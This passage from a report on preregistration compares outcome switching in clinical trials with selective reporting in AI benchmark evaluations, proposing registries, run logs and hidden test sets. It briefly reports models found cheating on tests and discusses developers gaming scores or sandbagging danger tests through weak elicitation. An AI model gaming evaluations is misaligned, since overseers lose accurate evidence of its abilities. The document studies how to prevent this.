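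There is a theoretical reason to change what journals reward as well as requiring preregistration. *Does p-Hacking Mitigate or Exacerbate the Effects of Publication Bias?* (2026) shows that p-hacking can either worsen or partly offset the bias that arises when journals prefer significant results. Suppose that a treatment's true effect equals one standard error, the typical size of a study's random error, and that journals publish only positive estimates above 1.96 standard errors. If everyone reports honestly, about 17% of studies get published, and their average estimate is about 2.5 times the true effect. If researchers with estimates between 1.5 and 1.96 instead nudge them up to 2.0, about 31% of studies get published, but the average published estimate falls to about 2.3 times the true effect. Preregistration that stopped the nudging would keep many weak findings out of the journals,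 but the published estimates would exaggerate the effect slightly more, because journals would still reject low estimates.

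## How registered studies still mislead, and what outside checking achieved

Registration may have had modest effects partly because researchers often depart from what they registered, for example by reporting a different primary outcome. They can also register after the trial has begun, describe the outcome too vaguely to check, edit the entry later or never post the results. Outsiders can use the public registries to count how often most of these problems occur, but getting anyone to correct them has been much harder.

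### Switching the primary outcome

Researchers testing an ultrasound treatment for tremor registered the severity of complications as their trial's primary outcome and the treatment's effect on tremor as a secondary outcome. In the published article, the primary outcome was the change in hand tremor after three months. Someone who read only the article wouldn't know that the researchers had planned to judge the treatment primarily by its safety.

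*Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (2023) reviewed 89 articles that had compared published studies, nearly all of them medical, with their registrations or protocols. It estimates that, on average, 29% to 37% of studies had at least one discrepancy in a primary outcome. In a new sample of studies, the figure could be expected to fall anywhere from 10% to 68%. The field, the year of the article and the source of the plan did not clearly explain this variation, so the average is a poor guide to any particular group of trials.

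A discrepancy counts as outcome switching only if the researchers don't disclose it, but 57 of the 89 articles did not report how many studies had disclosed their discrepancies. The 29% to 37% therefore includes some disclosed changes, though these were probably a minority. Where the review could make an estimate, only 4% to 19% of studies with a discrepancy disclosed it. If that is typical, removing the disclosed cases would lower an average of 33% to between 27% and 32%.

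It is less clear how much these changes make the treatments look better. About half of the discrepancies that could be assessed (49% to 66%) favoured a statistically significant result. But studies with a discrepancy were no more likely than others to report significant results, and may have been less likely. When researchers omit an outcome, outsiders usually can't tell whether its result was disappointing.

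In *Comparison of Clinical Trial Changes in Primary Outcome and Reported Intervention Effect*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2019) measured the size of the reported benefits instead. They compared articles with registrations for 389 trials and found that 130 (33%) had changed a primary outcome, mostly by dropping a registered outcome or introducing a new one. Reported effects were 16% larger on average in the changed trials. If a drug appeared to cut the odds of a bad outcome by 20% in an unchanged trial, the equivalent cut in a changed trial would be about 33%. However, when Chen and colleagues left out trials with more than two treatment groups, the difference shrank to 4%, which could easily be chance.

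More recent trials look similar. Shang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes*, examined trials published from 2017 to 2021 in 12 journals on digestive and liver diseases. Of the 285 trials whose primary outcomes they could compare, 76 (27%) had a discrepancy. The most common was a change in when the researchers measured the outcome. This can matter as much as changing the outcome itself, because a drug that helps after three months may no longer help after a year.

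### Late, vague and edited entries

A registration can match the article perfectly because the researchers wrote the registration after seeing some results. Gopal, Wallach and colleagues (2018), in *Adherence to the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors' (ICMJE) prospective registration*, illustrate this with a trial that measures kidney function after six weeks. If the researchers enrol the first patients in February and register the trial in November, they could have had the first results for more than six months before registering.

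Gopal and colleagues checked trials in ten leading journals of US specialist societies. Of the 439 registered trials, 23% had registered more than 30 days after enrolment began, and 15% had registered late enough that researchers could have seen primary-outcome data from their first patients. This doesn't show that they looked, or that a few early results would have told them much. But Chen and colleagues found that 92 of the 559 trials in their initial sample (16.5%) had registered after the whole trial was complete, when researchers could have known the full results.

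Late registration also makes outcome switching look rarer than it is. *Comparison of registered and published outcomes in randomized controlled trials* (Jones, Keil and colleagues, 2015) reviewed 27 studies of the problem and found a median discrepancy rate of 31%. Among the studies that used only outcomes registered in advance, the median was 41%. This difference would be expected if late registrants enter the outcome they are about to publish. The evidence is thin, though, and the four articles in the 2023 review that directly compared trials registered in advance with those registered late were too imprecise to show a difference.

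Other registry entries are on time but too vague to check. Gopal and colleagues mention a registered outcome that amounted to "efficacy of intervention", which would fit almost any article. Of the 559 trials Chen and colleagues examined, 74 (13.2%) registered no primary outcome or an unclear one.

Even a more specific entry can leave room for choice. Gopal and colleagues would count a registration of "anxiety level" as consistent with an article that used the Hamilton Anxiety Rating Scale, since nothing in the article contradicts the entry. But researchers who measured anxiety on three scales could publish whichever looked best, and comparing the article with the registry would not reveal the choice. If the treatment did nothing and the scales were independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% level would be 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. Real anxiety scales are correlated, so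 the chance would be lower.

Four of the 559 trials Chen and colleagues examined had no registration. Subtracting these, the late and unclear registrations, and the 130 trials with a changed outcome leaves 259. So a reader could confirm that the article used a primary outcome registered before the trial ended for only 46% of the trials. The usual figure, that about a third of trials have a discrepancy, makes the record look better because it leaves out trials that nobody can check.

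Researchers can also edit an entry while the trial is under way. The ClinicalTrials.gov entry for PATHWAY-2, a trial of drugs for treatment-resistant high blood pressure, listed different outcomes in February and July 2015. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) reports that neither set matched the trial's June 2015 protocol. Chen and colleagues cite an analysis of trials registered between 1999 and 2012, in which 32% had changed their primary outcomes between the listed start and completion dates. Anyone can look up earlier versions of an entry, but a reader who checks only the current one may find that it matches the article and miss the change.

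### What five journals did with 58 letters

Most researchers who study outcome switching count cases and publish the total, but Goldacre and colleagues also tried to get each case corrected. Their project, COMPare, covered every trial published over six weeks in late 2015 in five leading medical journals. All five were listed as endorsing CONSORT, a reporting standard that requires researchers to report every planned outcome and explain any change made after the trial began.

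The team compared each article with a protocol from before the trial or, if none was public, with the registry entry. They counted a change as correct reporting if the article disclosed it. Whenever they found an undisclosed discrepancy, they sent the journal a short letter for publication. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues' main *COMPare* paper (2019) gives these results:

| Journal | Trials checked | Primary outcomes correctly reported | Letters sent | Letters published |
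|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 4 of 9 | 5 | 5 |
| *BMJ* | 3 | 1 of 4 | 2 | 2 |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 18 of 22 | 11 | 0 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 24 of 34 | 20 | 16 |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 27 of 28 | 20 | 0 |
| Total | 67 | 74 of 97 | 58 | 23 |

The 58 letters make the problem look more serious than it was in many of these trials. The trials had an average of about 12 planned secondary outcomes each, and leaving out one without explanation was enough to prompt a letter. Thirteen of the 67 trials (19%) failed to report a planned primary outcome. Trials in the *New England Journal* reported all but one of their primary outcomes correctly, although they reported fewer than half of the secondary ones.

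Publishing a letter didn't necessarily bring it to readers' attention. *The Lancet* took 150 days on average to print one. The *BMJ* published both of its letters only as online comments, but it also formally corrected one trial report.

Editors gave several reasons for not acting. *JAMA* and the *New England Journal* said there wasn't space to report every planned outcome. Yet the articles in the sample added an average of 5.4 unplanned outcomes each without identifying them as new. *JAMA* said inaccurate registry entries were more a matter for those who oversee the registries. The *New England Journal* said it had never required authors to comply with CONSORT, and that any interested reader could compare the article with the registration and protocol. That comparison took Goldacre and colleagues between one and seven hours for each trial.

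The *New England Journal* also told reporters that the team had made mistakes. In one case, its editors said that a hepatitis C trial outcome the team had listed as missing was in a table. The table gave virus levels in the fourth week of treatment, whereas the researchers had planned to report them four weeks after treatment ended. This account comes from Goldacre and colleagues, who had an interest in the dispute. But they put their assessment of every trial online for others to check, and they acknowledge two errors among the 756 discrepancies they identified.

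Authors were more willing than editors to respond, and 20 teams replied to the 23 published letters. Some argued that trials are hard work or that other issues mattered more. Others said the discrepancies weren't meant to manipulate the findings. This may well be true, but readers can't verify it, and registration is meant to make such trust unnecessary. COMPare had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the letters made anyone report later trials more accurately.

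### When a change is justified

Researchers often have good reasons to change an outcome. In one *Lancet* trial, they had planned to measure how long patients stayed in hospital. They instead reported survivors' length of stay and the time until death separately, because a treatment that killed patients quickly would shorten the average stay and so appear to help. This was a better analysis than the registered one. *Annals* editors said that planned outcomes can turn out to be "suboptimal or wrong".

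CONSORT allows such changes, and one sentence in the *Lancet* article would have been enough to comply, but the article did not mention this change. Across the whole sample, articles identified only 14% of their added outcomes as new. Without such disclosure, readers can't distinguish a sensible correction from a change made to get a better result.

The PATHWAY-2 researchers had a stronger defence. They said they had published a detailed analysis plan, and listed all their outcomes on the registry, before anyone knew which patients had received which drug. If so, they couldn't have chosen outcomes to favour a particular drug. This defence depends on the blinding having held. Readers still had to reconcile several conflicting documents to learn that the plan had changed.

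Other authors said they had disclosed the change elsewhere. One team cited a protocol it had sent to the journal, which contained outcomes missing from the published version. Readers had no access to that protocol, so they could not check it. The hospital-stay trial team said its article had announced a later publication on costs, but Goldacre and colleagues could not find the announcement. Disclosure in a separate document is better than none, but most doctors will read only the article.

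Editors at *Annals* argued that registry entries are often vague or out of date, and said they relied mainly on the protocol. Some entries are poor, but none of the five *Annals* trials had a public protocol from before the trial began, so outsiders had only the registry. The 2023 review also found no clear difference in discrepancy rates between articles that used registries and those that used other sources, such as protocols submitted to ethics boards. Outdated registry entries therefore seem unlikely to explain most of the problem.

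### A data sheet for peer reviewers

Correcting a published article is awkward for everyone involved, so it may be easier to catch a switched outcome before the journal accepts the article. Jones, Adams and colleagues (2022) tested this at 13 medical journals. All the journals began with their usual procedures, then switched in random order to one that gave peer reviewers a data sheet. The sheet stated whether and when the researchers had registered the trial, and which primary outcome was on the registry when enrolment began. The reviewers didn't know they were in a study.

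The data sheets had no detectable effect. The journals accepted 173 of the 419 manuscripts. Under the usual procedure, 40 of the 105 published articles (38%) had a primary outcome that matched a clear entry registered in advance. With the data sheets, 27 of 68 (40%) did. After adjustment for differences between journals and over time, the estimated effect was −6 percentage points, with a margin of error from −27 to +15. A moderate improvement is possible, but the study gives no reason to expect one.

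The editors who made the decisions could also see the data sheets, so ignorance doesn't explain this result. But nobody had to act on the information. A reviewer could notice a mismatch and not mention it, and an editor could accept the article anyway.

Editors may have paid more attention to whether a registration existed. *Peer Reviewed Evaluation of Registered End Points of Randomized Trials*, a conference abstract by Jones, Adams and colleagues, reports that the journals accepted 47% of trials registered in advance and 21% of unregistered ones. Better-run trials are more likely to be registered, so this gap may partly reflect quality. Editors might also reasonably enforce a rule that takes a minute to check before one that takes hours. Still, in Shang and colleagues' sample, 41 of the 282 trials (14.5%) in journals that required registration were unregistered.

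### Results that never appear

A missing result should be the easiest failure to detect, because the registry lists the trial and the law sets a reporting deadline, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) enforces. In April 2026 the agency announced that 29.6% of trials very likely to be subject to the reporting law had no results on ClinicalTrials.gov (FDA, 2026). On 30 March it had sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers responsible for over 3,000 trials. Some recipients may have already submitted results that had not yet passed the registry's quality checks.

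Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, accused companies of suppressing unfavourable results "far too often". The announcement included no evidence on how many of the missing results were unfavourable, and some researchers probably just neglected the paperwork. But Oostrom found that companies were more likely to publish trials in which their own drug had done well, which suggests that the gaps aren't random.

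The reminders asked for voluntary compliance. The FDA can go further by sending a pre-notice, then a formal notice of noncompliance. A recipient that does not fix the problem within 30 days may face a daily fine. At $10,000 a day, a company that failed to comply for another year could owe about $3.65 million for a single trial.

The FDA rarely gets that far. FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't* reports that by 24 April 2026 the agency had sent 232 pre-notices since 2013 and eight formal notices since 2021. At about 18 pre-notices a year, the FDA would need roughly 170 years to send one for each of 3,000 trials. The fines column on the FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* enforcement page was empty for all eight formal notices.

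Enforcement has increased slightly. The number of formal notices has doubled since April 2023, from four to eight, including one sent to Mezzion Pharma in January 2026. *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (Russo, 2026) reports that in October the FDA sent letters to two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex Pharma, for failing to report trial results. The FDA also agreed to make its pre-notices public after a petition from the campaign group Universities Allied for Essential Medicines. It refused the group's request to impose fines, citing its discretion (Citeline, *Clinical Trial Reporting*).

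Formal notices may well work when the FDA sends them. Its page lists a response letter for six of the eight recipients, dated between three and a half and ten months after the notice. Eight cases are too few to show how thousands of others would react, but they suggest that the FDA could achieve more by sending more notices, even if it never collected a fine.

### Who can detect a problem and who can act on it

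Registration has made selective reporting in medicine much easier to detect. Without a dated record of the planned outcomes, Goldacre and colleagues would have had nothing to compare the articles with. But the people who checked the articles had no power to correct what they found. Journals could have required corrections and the FDA could have imposed fines, but they seldom did.

The same division exists for missing results. The University of Oxford's Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science runs a public website that lists overdue US trials and calculates the fines the government could have imposed. According to the institute's *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, it does this because the FDA doesn't publicly track compliance. The institute can embarrass a company, which may sometimes be enough, but it can't force the company to post its results.

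Institutions have changed researchers' behaviour by withholding something they wanted, as journals did in 2005 by making registration a condition of publication. Journals could discourage undisclosed switching the same way, by refusing to publish an article until its authors list every change from the registered plan. That would also shift the work of checking from readers to authors, who already know what they changed. Someone would still have to check a sample of the lists, since an author could leave a change out.

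A reporting standard for AI evaluations has a similar weakness. A grader using STREAM could find a missing test by comparing a developer's report with its preregistered plan, but could not make the developer publish the result. According to the 2023 review, rules without monitoring or consequences can do harm by giving a false impression of rigour. Readers who see that an AI developer preregistered its tests could easily make the same mistake as a doctor who sees a registration number and assumes that somebody has compared the article with the plan.

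## Preregistering an AI evaluation

An AI developer can often run a benchmark privately in a few hours and register the evaluation plan afterwards. The registry's timestamp proves when the developer filed the plan, but not that the developer didn't yet know the result. Preregistration in medicine mostly avoids this problem because a trial has no results before it enrols anyone.

*Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) describes an unusually careful test of Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Before collecting data, the researchers put their predictions, pass marks, exact prompts and grading scripts into one file and recorded its hash, a short code that changes if anybody alters the file. Any later version gets its own hash, and they flag results that depend on it. This stops researchers from quietly loosening a pass mark after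 a disappointing result, but it can't show that nobody tried the prompts before the file existed.

### PREP-Eval, phase by phase

Carro, Burnell and colleagues, in *PREP-Eval*, offer what they believe is the first standard procedure for AI evaluations that includes preregistration. It has six phases:

1. **Goals.** Evaluators state why they are testing, what would count as success, and what staff, money and computing power they have.
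2. **Design.** They survey the available methods, choose some and decide how to analyse the data. Popularity alone is not a good enough reason to choose a benchmark.
3. **Plan.** They write up these decisions and file them in a timestamped repository, publicly or privately.
4. **Data collection.** They set up the test, run a small pilot if they need one, and then run the full test.
5. **Analysis.** They explore the data, carry out the planned analysis and check its assumptions.
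6. **Review.** They draw conclusions and file a final report that explains every deviation from the plan.

Evaluators may deviate at almost any point if they explain why. In phase 4, they can change the procedure in response to a pilot. In phase 5, they can revise the analysis, and even the rules for excluding tasks, after looking at the data. Some of this freedom is necessary, since a broken task may be noticed only when every model fails it. But a developer could look for faults only in the tasks its own model failed, and truthfully document each one. The protocol doesn't explicitly require evaluators to report a score with the excluded tasks included, which would show readers how much the exclusions mattered.

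Carro and colleagues recognise that evaluators might secretly run a study before registering it. They expect public registration to discourage this, because reviewers may ask for changes to the plan. This deterrent works fairly well in psychology, where a change can mean recruiting new participants. It is weaker for an AI benchmark, which Norwell could rerun overnight with the requested change.

One of the protocol's worked examples unintentionally shows that a plan written after a study can look like one written before it. Carro and colleagues applied PREP-Eval to a 2023 study that searched for prompts that would make GPT-3 state falsehoods. Their reconstructed plan aims to raise the share of false statements from about 30% to more than 70%, but the study had already reported 30% and 74%. They disclose that the study's team registered nothing, but a reader couldn't tell that from the wording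 of the target.

They also say that PREP-Eval is not suited to very short timelines or to routine tests with standard methods. Most of the benchmarks in the table published at a model's launch are both hurried and routine. PREP-Eval is more useful when the results will be used as evidence in an audit or a high-stakes decision, such as whether a model is too dangerous to release.

### Declaring earlier runs

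In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro argues that cheap, fast experiments make preregistration more necessary, because researchers can easily try different settings until one works. Vaccaro is responding to the economist Horton and colleagues, who doubted the benefit of preregistering an experiment that costs $1 and takes 30 seconds. In a simulation with 2,430 combinations of models, prompts and other choices, Vaccaro measured anchoring, the tendency of an earlier number to pull a later estimate towards it. Depending on the combination, the models showed strong anchoring, none, or the reverse.

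Cheap runs increase the need for a plan, but they also let researchers search for a favorable setup before filing one, and a plan constrains only the work done after it is filed. Vaccaro's template therefore requires researchers to disclose their pilot history, including how many prompts they tried, which models they tested and whether early results shaped the hypothesis. They must also attest that the main data collection hasn't started. Under this template, Norwell would have to disclose its 12 configurations or make a false statement on a dated record.

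Vaccaro focuses mainly on experiments that treat models as participants, such as economic games, and considers ordinary benchmarks less vulnerable because their questions and scoring are fixed. Parupudi's 26 configurations suggest that evaluators still have plenty of choice when the questions are fixed.

*Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) splits registration into two forms. Before training a model, researchers complete the first form, which states the question, the data, the measures of success and the comparison methods. After tuning but before opening the test data, they complete the second, which describes the final model, any changes to the first form and whether they have already seen the test data. Researchers can tune freely between the two forms, so this fits AI development better than a single plan filed at the start. Norwell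 could name its benchmarks and comparison methods early, tune its harness on practice tasks, and register the harness just before the final test.

Six PhD students tried the forms on the task of predicting depression from a survey of teenagers. Several needed reminders to commit to one choice instead of listing options. When the researchers asked what they would do if the test score disappointed them, three described going back to the test data in ways that could bias the score unless they fully reported doing so, even though they had just heard why this was a problem. Six students are a tiny sample, but none had a commercial reason to inflate the score. Jessica Hullman, in *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling*, a blog post about the same project, concedes that "it's still an honor system".

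### Waiting for a model that doesn't exist

*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, by Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, offers a better solution to the timing problem. Researchers commit to a procedure and run it on the first eligible model released afterwards. They can refine the procedure on current models first, but the registration must say which future models are eligible. Because the model has not been released when they register, outsiders cannot search for settings that suit it.

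The team tested this on two labelling tasks in which the true effect was zero. In one, models judged whether each of 100 peer reviews from 2020 was AI-generated. The reviews predate public chatbots, so the true share was presumably 0%, and the team counted a configuration as manipulated if it labelled at least 3% as AI-generated. In the other, models judged which day had fewer calories in each of 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days. They should have picked the second day about half the time, and the team set the threshold for manipulation at 53%.

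They used 11 configurations and 20 models from four companies. The configurations varied the prompt, the sampling settings and whether the model saw items one at a time or in batches. When a configuration crossed the threshold on one model, they checked whether it did so again on the next model with usable output.

| | Peer reviews | Food diaries |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulated results | 23 | 44 |
| Failed to carry over to the next model | 17 (73.9%) | 32 (72.7%) |
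| 95% margin of error | 54% to 88% | 58% to 84% |

The team also followed its own rule, registering the procedure on 25 March 2026, six days before the first eligible model, Grok 4.20, came out. Seven configurations had met the threshold on the previous model, and six of them failed on Grok 4.20. Seven cases are too few for a precise failure rate, and are compatible with anything from about 49% to 97%.

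The low thresholds make the food-diary result harder to interpret. With 100 pairs, a result must reach 59% to be statistically significant, and only two of the 44 did. A fair coin would get at least 53 heads in 100 tosses about 31% of the time. Some of the 44 were therefore probably due to luck, and repeating the test on new diaries with the same model might also have exposed them.

The protocol can also be judged by comparing manipulated configurations with all usable results. In the food-diary task, 27% of the manipulated configurations crossed the line again on the next model, compared with 24% of all usable results, so having worked once gave a configuration almost no advantage. In the peer-review task, the figures were 26% and 12%, so some of the advantage carried over to the next model.

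The protocol didn't seem to hide real effects. When the team created real differences in the food diaries, the next model detected them about as often as a repeat test on the same model. The median wait was also short, at about ten days. Waiting for a newer model without registering would not have worked, because four of the six models released after the registration still had at least one configuration that crossed the threshold.

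### When the developer makes the next model

All of this concerns researchers who use language models as instruments, but Norwell makes the model, so its staff can use it for months before release. They could test a configuration on an unfinished version, register that configuration, and then release the model as if it were new to them. They could also release whichever variant does best under the registered configuration, or delay release until one does well.

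The closest data come from Thomas and colleagues, who checked each company's models separately. At least half of the manipulated configurations failed to carry over from one model to the company's next, though the samples were small. Up to half may therefore have carried over without anyone training the new model to suit them. This isn't always a fault in a developer's configuration, since a harness that helps every new Norwell model may simply be a good harness.

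Norwell could file its plan before training starts, when the model has no scores yet. But its engineers would then know which tests will count and have months to optimise the model for them, so a rule meant to prevent selective reporting would make the tests themselves easier to game. Hiding the test questions from Norwell would reduce this problem. Norwell may also guess from its older models' scores which benchmarks will favour the new one.

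The next-model rule works better for the rival's half of a comparison. Norwell can register a harness and prompts, then apply them to the first eligible model that a named rival releases, so it can't have searched for a setup in which that model does badly. This matters because Parupudi found far more room to lower a model's score than to raise it. But the result might arrive weeks after Norwell's launch.

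### A sample registration

Norwell's registration for its next model might look like this:

| Item | What Norwell commits to |
|---|---|
| Earlier runs | "We tried 12 configurations on practice tasks. We ran an unfinished version of this model on three of the eight benchmarks below and attach the scores." |
| Benchmarks | Eight named benchmarks, with version numbers and all their tasks. A missing score counts as a loss. |
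| Comparators | The newest model that each of two named rivals sells on the test date, at the highest effort setting open to customers. |
| Configuration | One standard harness for all three models, plus each company's own harness. Norwell files the prompts, tools, time limits, budgets and sampling settings. |
| Runs | Five per model, harness and benchmark. Norwell publishes every score and the average. |
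| Stopping rule | Stop after five runs, whatever the scores. Replace a run only if server errors affect more than 2% of tasks, apply this to all models, and publish the abandoned run. |
| Claim | Norwell will claim a lead in coding only if it is ahead by more than 2.5 points in the standard harness. |
| Release decision | If the model averages 60% or more on a named virology test in any configuration, with safeguards off, Norwell will delay release until it has added stronger safeguards. |
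| Deviations | For each change, Norwell gives the date, the reason, the scores it had already seen and the result under the original plan. |

The 2.5-point margin comes from the earlier 500-task example, in which an average of five runs had a standard deviation of 0.92 points. The difference between two such averages has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.92 ≈ 1.3 points. Two equally good models would therefore differ by more than 1.96 × 1.3 ≈ 2.5 points only one time in 20.

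The plan requires 240 runs (3 models × 2 harnesses × 8 benchmarks × 5 runs), while Norwell previously made 96 runs of its own model. Running long agent tasks that many times could be expensive. Norwell could register fewer runs for those benchmarks, as long as it registered a wider margin for claiming a lead.

If one of the benchmarks is private, readers also need to know how Norwell chose the tasks in it. Reuel and colleagues' wider framework covers whether an evaluation's builders registered their criteria for selecting and excluding tasks before building it.

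### Three kinds of selection

The sample plan would have exposed the flaws in Norwell's original report by requiring Norwell to print the rival's 71% beside its own 68% and to count the two benchmarks missing from its table as losses. But a developer that tests privately before filing can choose a plan it knows will favor its model. The table uses the earlier examples to show how much Norwell could still gain over an equally good rival if it chose its plan this way and then made fresh runs.

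| What Norwell selects | No plan | Plan filed before any testing | Plan filed after private testing, then fresh runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight benchmarks out of 20 | 87% chance of showing eight wins | 0.4% | Up to 87% |
| The best of ten runs | 3.2 points | None | None |
| The best of 12 configurations | 5.9 points | None on average | 4.0 points |

Fresh runs remove luck regardless of what Norwell knew when it registered, but they don't remove lasting advantages, such as benchmarks or a configuration that really suit its model. Late registration therefore still largely prevents Norwell from selecting lucky runs, but it does much less to prevent it from selecting favorable configurations and may do nothing to prevent it from selecting favorable benchmarks. The line about earlier runs is the most important one in the plan for those last two choices, and it is also the hardest to check.

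Even the protection against choosing runs fails if Norwell secretly does more than five runs after filing its plan and publishes the best. Norwell could also file 12 private plans, one for each configuration, and reveal only the one that worked. Thomas and colleagues note that existing registries have some defences against filing multiple plans. AsPredicted, a registration site, blocks near-duplicate plans, and the Open Science Framework makes every plan public after an embargo.

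### Fast-changing methods and weak elicitation

Developers could reasonably object that AI testing changes too fast for fixed plans. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro in February 2026 and withdrew the recommendation in July, so a plan filed in March to use it could have been out of date before launch. But the developer could still report the registered score, explain what went wrong and add a better test. Vaccaro's template also lets researchers plan for changes, for example by committing to use harder questions from a reserve set if a pilot shows accuracy above 90%.

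Researchers can change a preregistered evaluation often without hiding the changes. *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (2026) logged 147 amendments to its registered workflow, kept every negative result, and disclosed the amendments that affected a hypothesis next to the relevant finding. That disclosure matters most, because few readers will go through all 147 amendments.

The objection about elicitation is more serious. Suppose Norwell registers a virology test with three attempts per question, and its engineers later find a tool that doubles the score. If they stick to the plan, they will understate the danger. In a smaller case, one of Hofman and colleagues' students registered one way of filling in missing survey answers, later decided that another was better, and kept the first because of the plan.

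A company that wants a low score could deliberately register weak elicitation, and the registration would make a poor test look rigorous. Preregistration therefore needs a minimum standard for elicitation, such as the one in the EU's Code of Practice.

The rules for deviating from the plan can also differ between the two kinds of test. On tests of dangerous abilities, Norwell should be free to put in more effort than it planned, provided it publishes every result and bases its release decision on the highest score. On tests of useful abilities, it should report results from any improved setup separately from the registered score. Extra effort then makes the danger assessment more cautious without inflating the comparison with rivals.

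### Who has registered, and where plans could go

There is no public record of a frontier developer preregistering an evaluation of its own model. STREAM's drafters graded three 2025 model reports, and none stated concrete conditions that would have changed the developer's conclusion. In June 2026, 0.0% of the records in Reuel and colleagues' tool had a preregistration link. A developer may have filed a plan privately with a government institute. The UK's AI Security Institute uses preregistration in its own testing, according to Carro and colleagues.

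Developers have made some narrower commitments. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists 12 companies with published policies, which typically name abilities that would require new safeguards. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) notes that one developer's system card gives scores that would confirm or rule out a dangerous biological ability. These policies and thresholds are useful, but they don't commit a company to a number of runs or a comparator. And if a threshold first appears in the same document as the score, readers can't tell whether the developer set it before seeing the score.

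Smaller developers have shown that going further is practical. *Aegix Pulse* (2026) describes how the developers of a system that writes personalised content fixed their dataset, scoring and stopping criteria before the formal test. They limited how many times they could modify the system and kept every failed attempt. Once they had seen the formal dataset, they could not tune a later version of the system on it and still present results on that dataset as independent evidence.

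A frontier developer that wanted to do the same could use a general registry such as the Open Science Framework, but no registry is dedicated to AI evaluations. Carro and colleagues say somebody will need to maintain one, but don't specify who should receive and manage the plans. Thomas and colleagues suggest a public registry of all preregistered analyses that use language models.

*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes national databases of frontier models. Before public deployment, developers would have to report details such as a model's size, training data and computing power. Governments might be able to build on this idea by also requiring a test plan at an earlier stage, such as the start of training. They could then compare the promised tests with those in the launch report.

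It is unclear who would make developers use a registry. *Reproducibility* (2025) calls for mandatory preregistration in AI research and acknowledges that publishers and reviewers would have to agree to it. Medical journals could require researchers to register trials in 2005 because researchers needed to publish. An AI company can put its scores on its own website, so a journal or conference rule wouldn't cover most of the score tables released with new models.

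## Tests, logs and audits outside the developer's control

Whether or not a developer preregisters its tests, outsiders can keep the record of its runs, write the questions, limit its attempts, repeat its tests or inspect its internal data. These measures stop different kinds of selection, but a developer can still influence most of them by choosing who tests its model and what they may publish.

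### A log of every run

A complete run log would expose nearly every kind of selective reporting. Norwell's harness could open an entry when each run starts, recording the model version, benchmark, configuration and time, and add the score when the run ends. If the harness sends each opening entry straight to an outside body, Norwell can't delete a run from the log after seeing a poor score, and it would have to explain any entry without a score.

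An auditor could keep the log private and publish a short summary beside each score, such as "the best of 12 configurations, which ranged from 59% to 68%". That would be enough for readers to discount Norwell's 68%. The auditor could also confirm that Norwell had tested the rival's model in its own harness and got 71%.

The main weakness is that an engineer can copy a public benchmark to another machine and run it without the logging software. An auditor could look for such runs by comparing the log with computing records. Suppose 10% of Norwell's test jobs are missing from the log and the auditor traces 30 test jobs picked at random from a cloud provider's records. The chance of finding at least one missing job is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%. But this assumes the auditor can recognise a test job. A run of GPQA Diamond has only 198 questions, so it looks much like ordinary use of the model. A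 company with its own data centres also controls the computing records.

Developers also test unfinished models constantly to catch faults in training, so a log could contain thousands of runs unrelated to the released model, and somebody has to decide which runs count. A rule covering only the final version would be too narrow, because Norwell could try its configurations on the previous day's version.

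The evidence that logs help expose gaming is indirect. Hamin and Edelman read the records of individual attempts and found models cheating on tests, which the scores alone would not have revealed. In medicine, outsiders could detect switched outcomes in clinical trials only because a dated record of the planned outcomes existed, though detection seldom led to a correction.

### Hidden questions and limited attempts

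A tester can prevent a developer from training on a test by keeping the questions secret. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues cite a check in which GPT-4 solved all ten older problems from the programming site Codeforces but none of the ten recent ones. This suggests it had memorised the older problems.

Hiding the questions protects the test, but a developer who decides whether to publish the score can still report results selectively. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology handles both problems in its test of face recognition software. It keeps the images secret, often even after the test is over, runs every company's software in the same environment, and publishes the results itself.

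Truong and colleagues recommend keeping a test's questions private while publishing its design, including what the test is meant to measure and the evidence that it does. The SAT, the US college admissions test, works this way. They contrast the SAT with SEAL, a set of leaderboards from Scale AI, where outsiders see the broad task categories but not the datasets. They warn that a company that builds a benchmark, scores models on it and also sells access or consulting may shape the benchmark to suit its clients.

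Test questions are hard to keep secret from AI developers. A tester who uses a commercial model normally sends the full text of every question to the developer's servers, and the developer could log the questions and train its next model on them. To guard against this, the tester needs a binding promise from the developer not to do this, a supply of new questions, or a copy of the model on a machine that the developer can't monitor.

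Even with secret questions, Norwell could submit its model many times and publish the best score. The table shows the average gain from doing this, assuming, as before, that the score from a single run on 500 tasks has a standard deviation of 2.05 points and the configurations' true scores have a standard deviation of 3 points.

| Submissions allowed | Gain from rerunning one configuration | Gain from trying a new configuration each time |
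|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | None |
| 3 | 1.7 points | 3.1 points |
| 12 | 3.3 points | 5.9 points |
| 50 | 4.6 points | 8.2 points |

A limit on submissions has to be strict to achieve much. Cutting submissions from 50 to 12 removes less than a third of the gain, and even a limit of three leaves an advantage larger than the gap between many leading models. Publishing every submission would be better, since readers could see the whole range of results.

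Competitions on the website Kaggle give participants feedback on one part of the data while they develop their methods, but base the final ranking on a separate hidden part. Participants can learn from repeated attempts, but they can't select an attempt because it scored well by luck on the hidden data.

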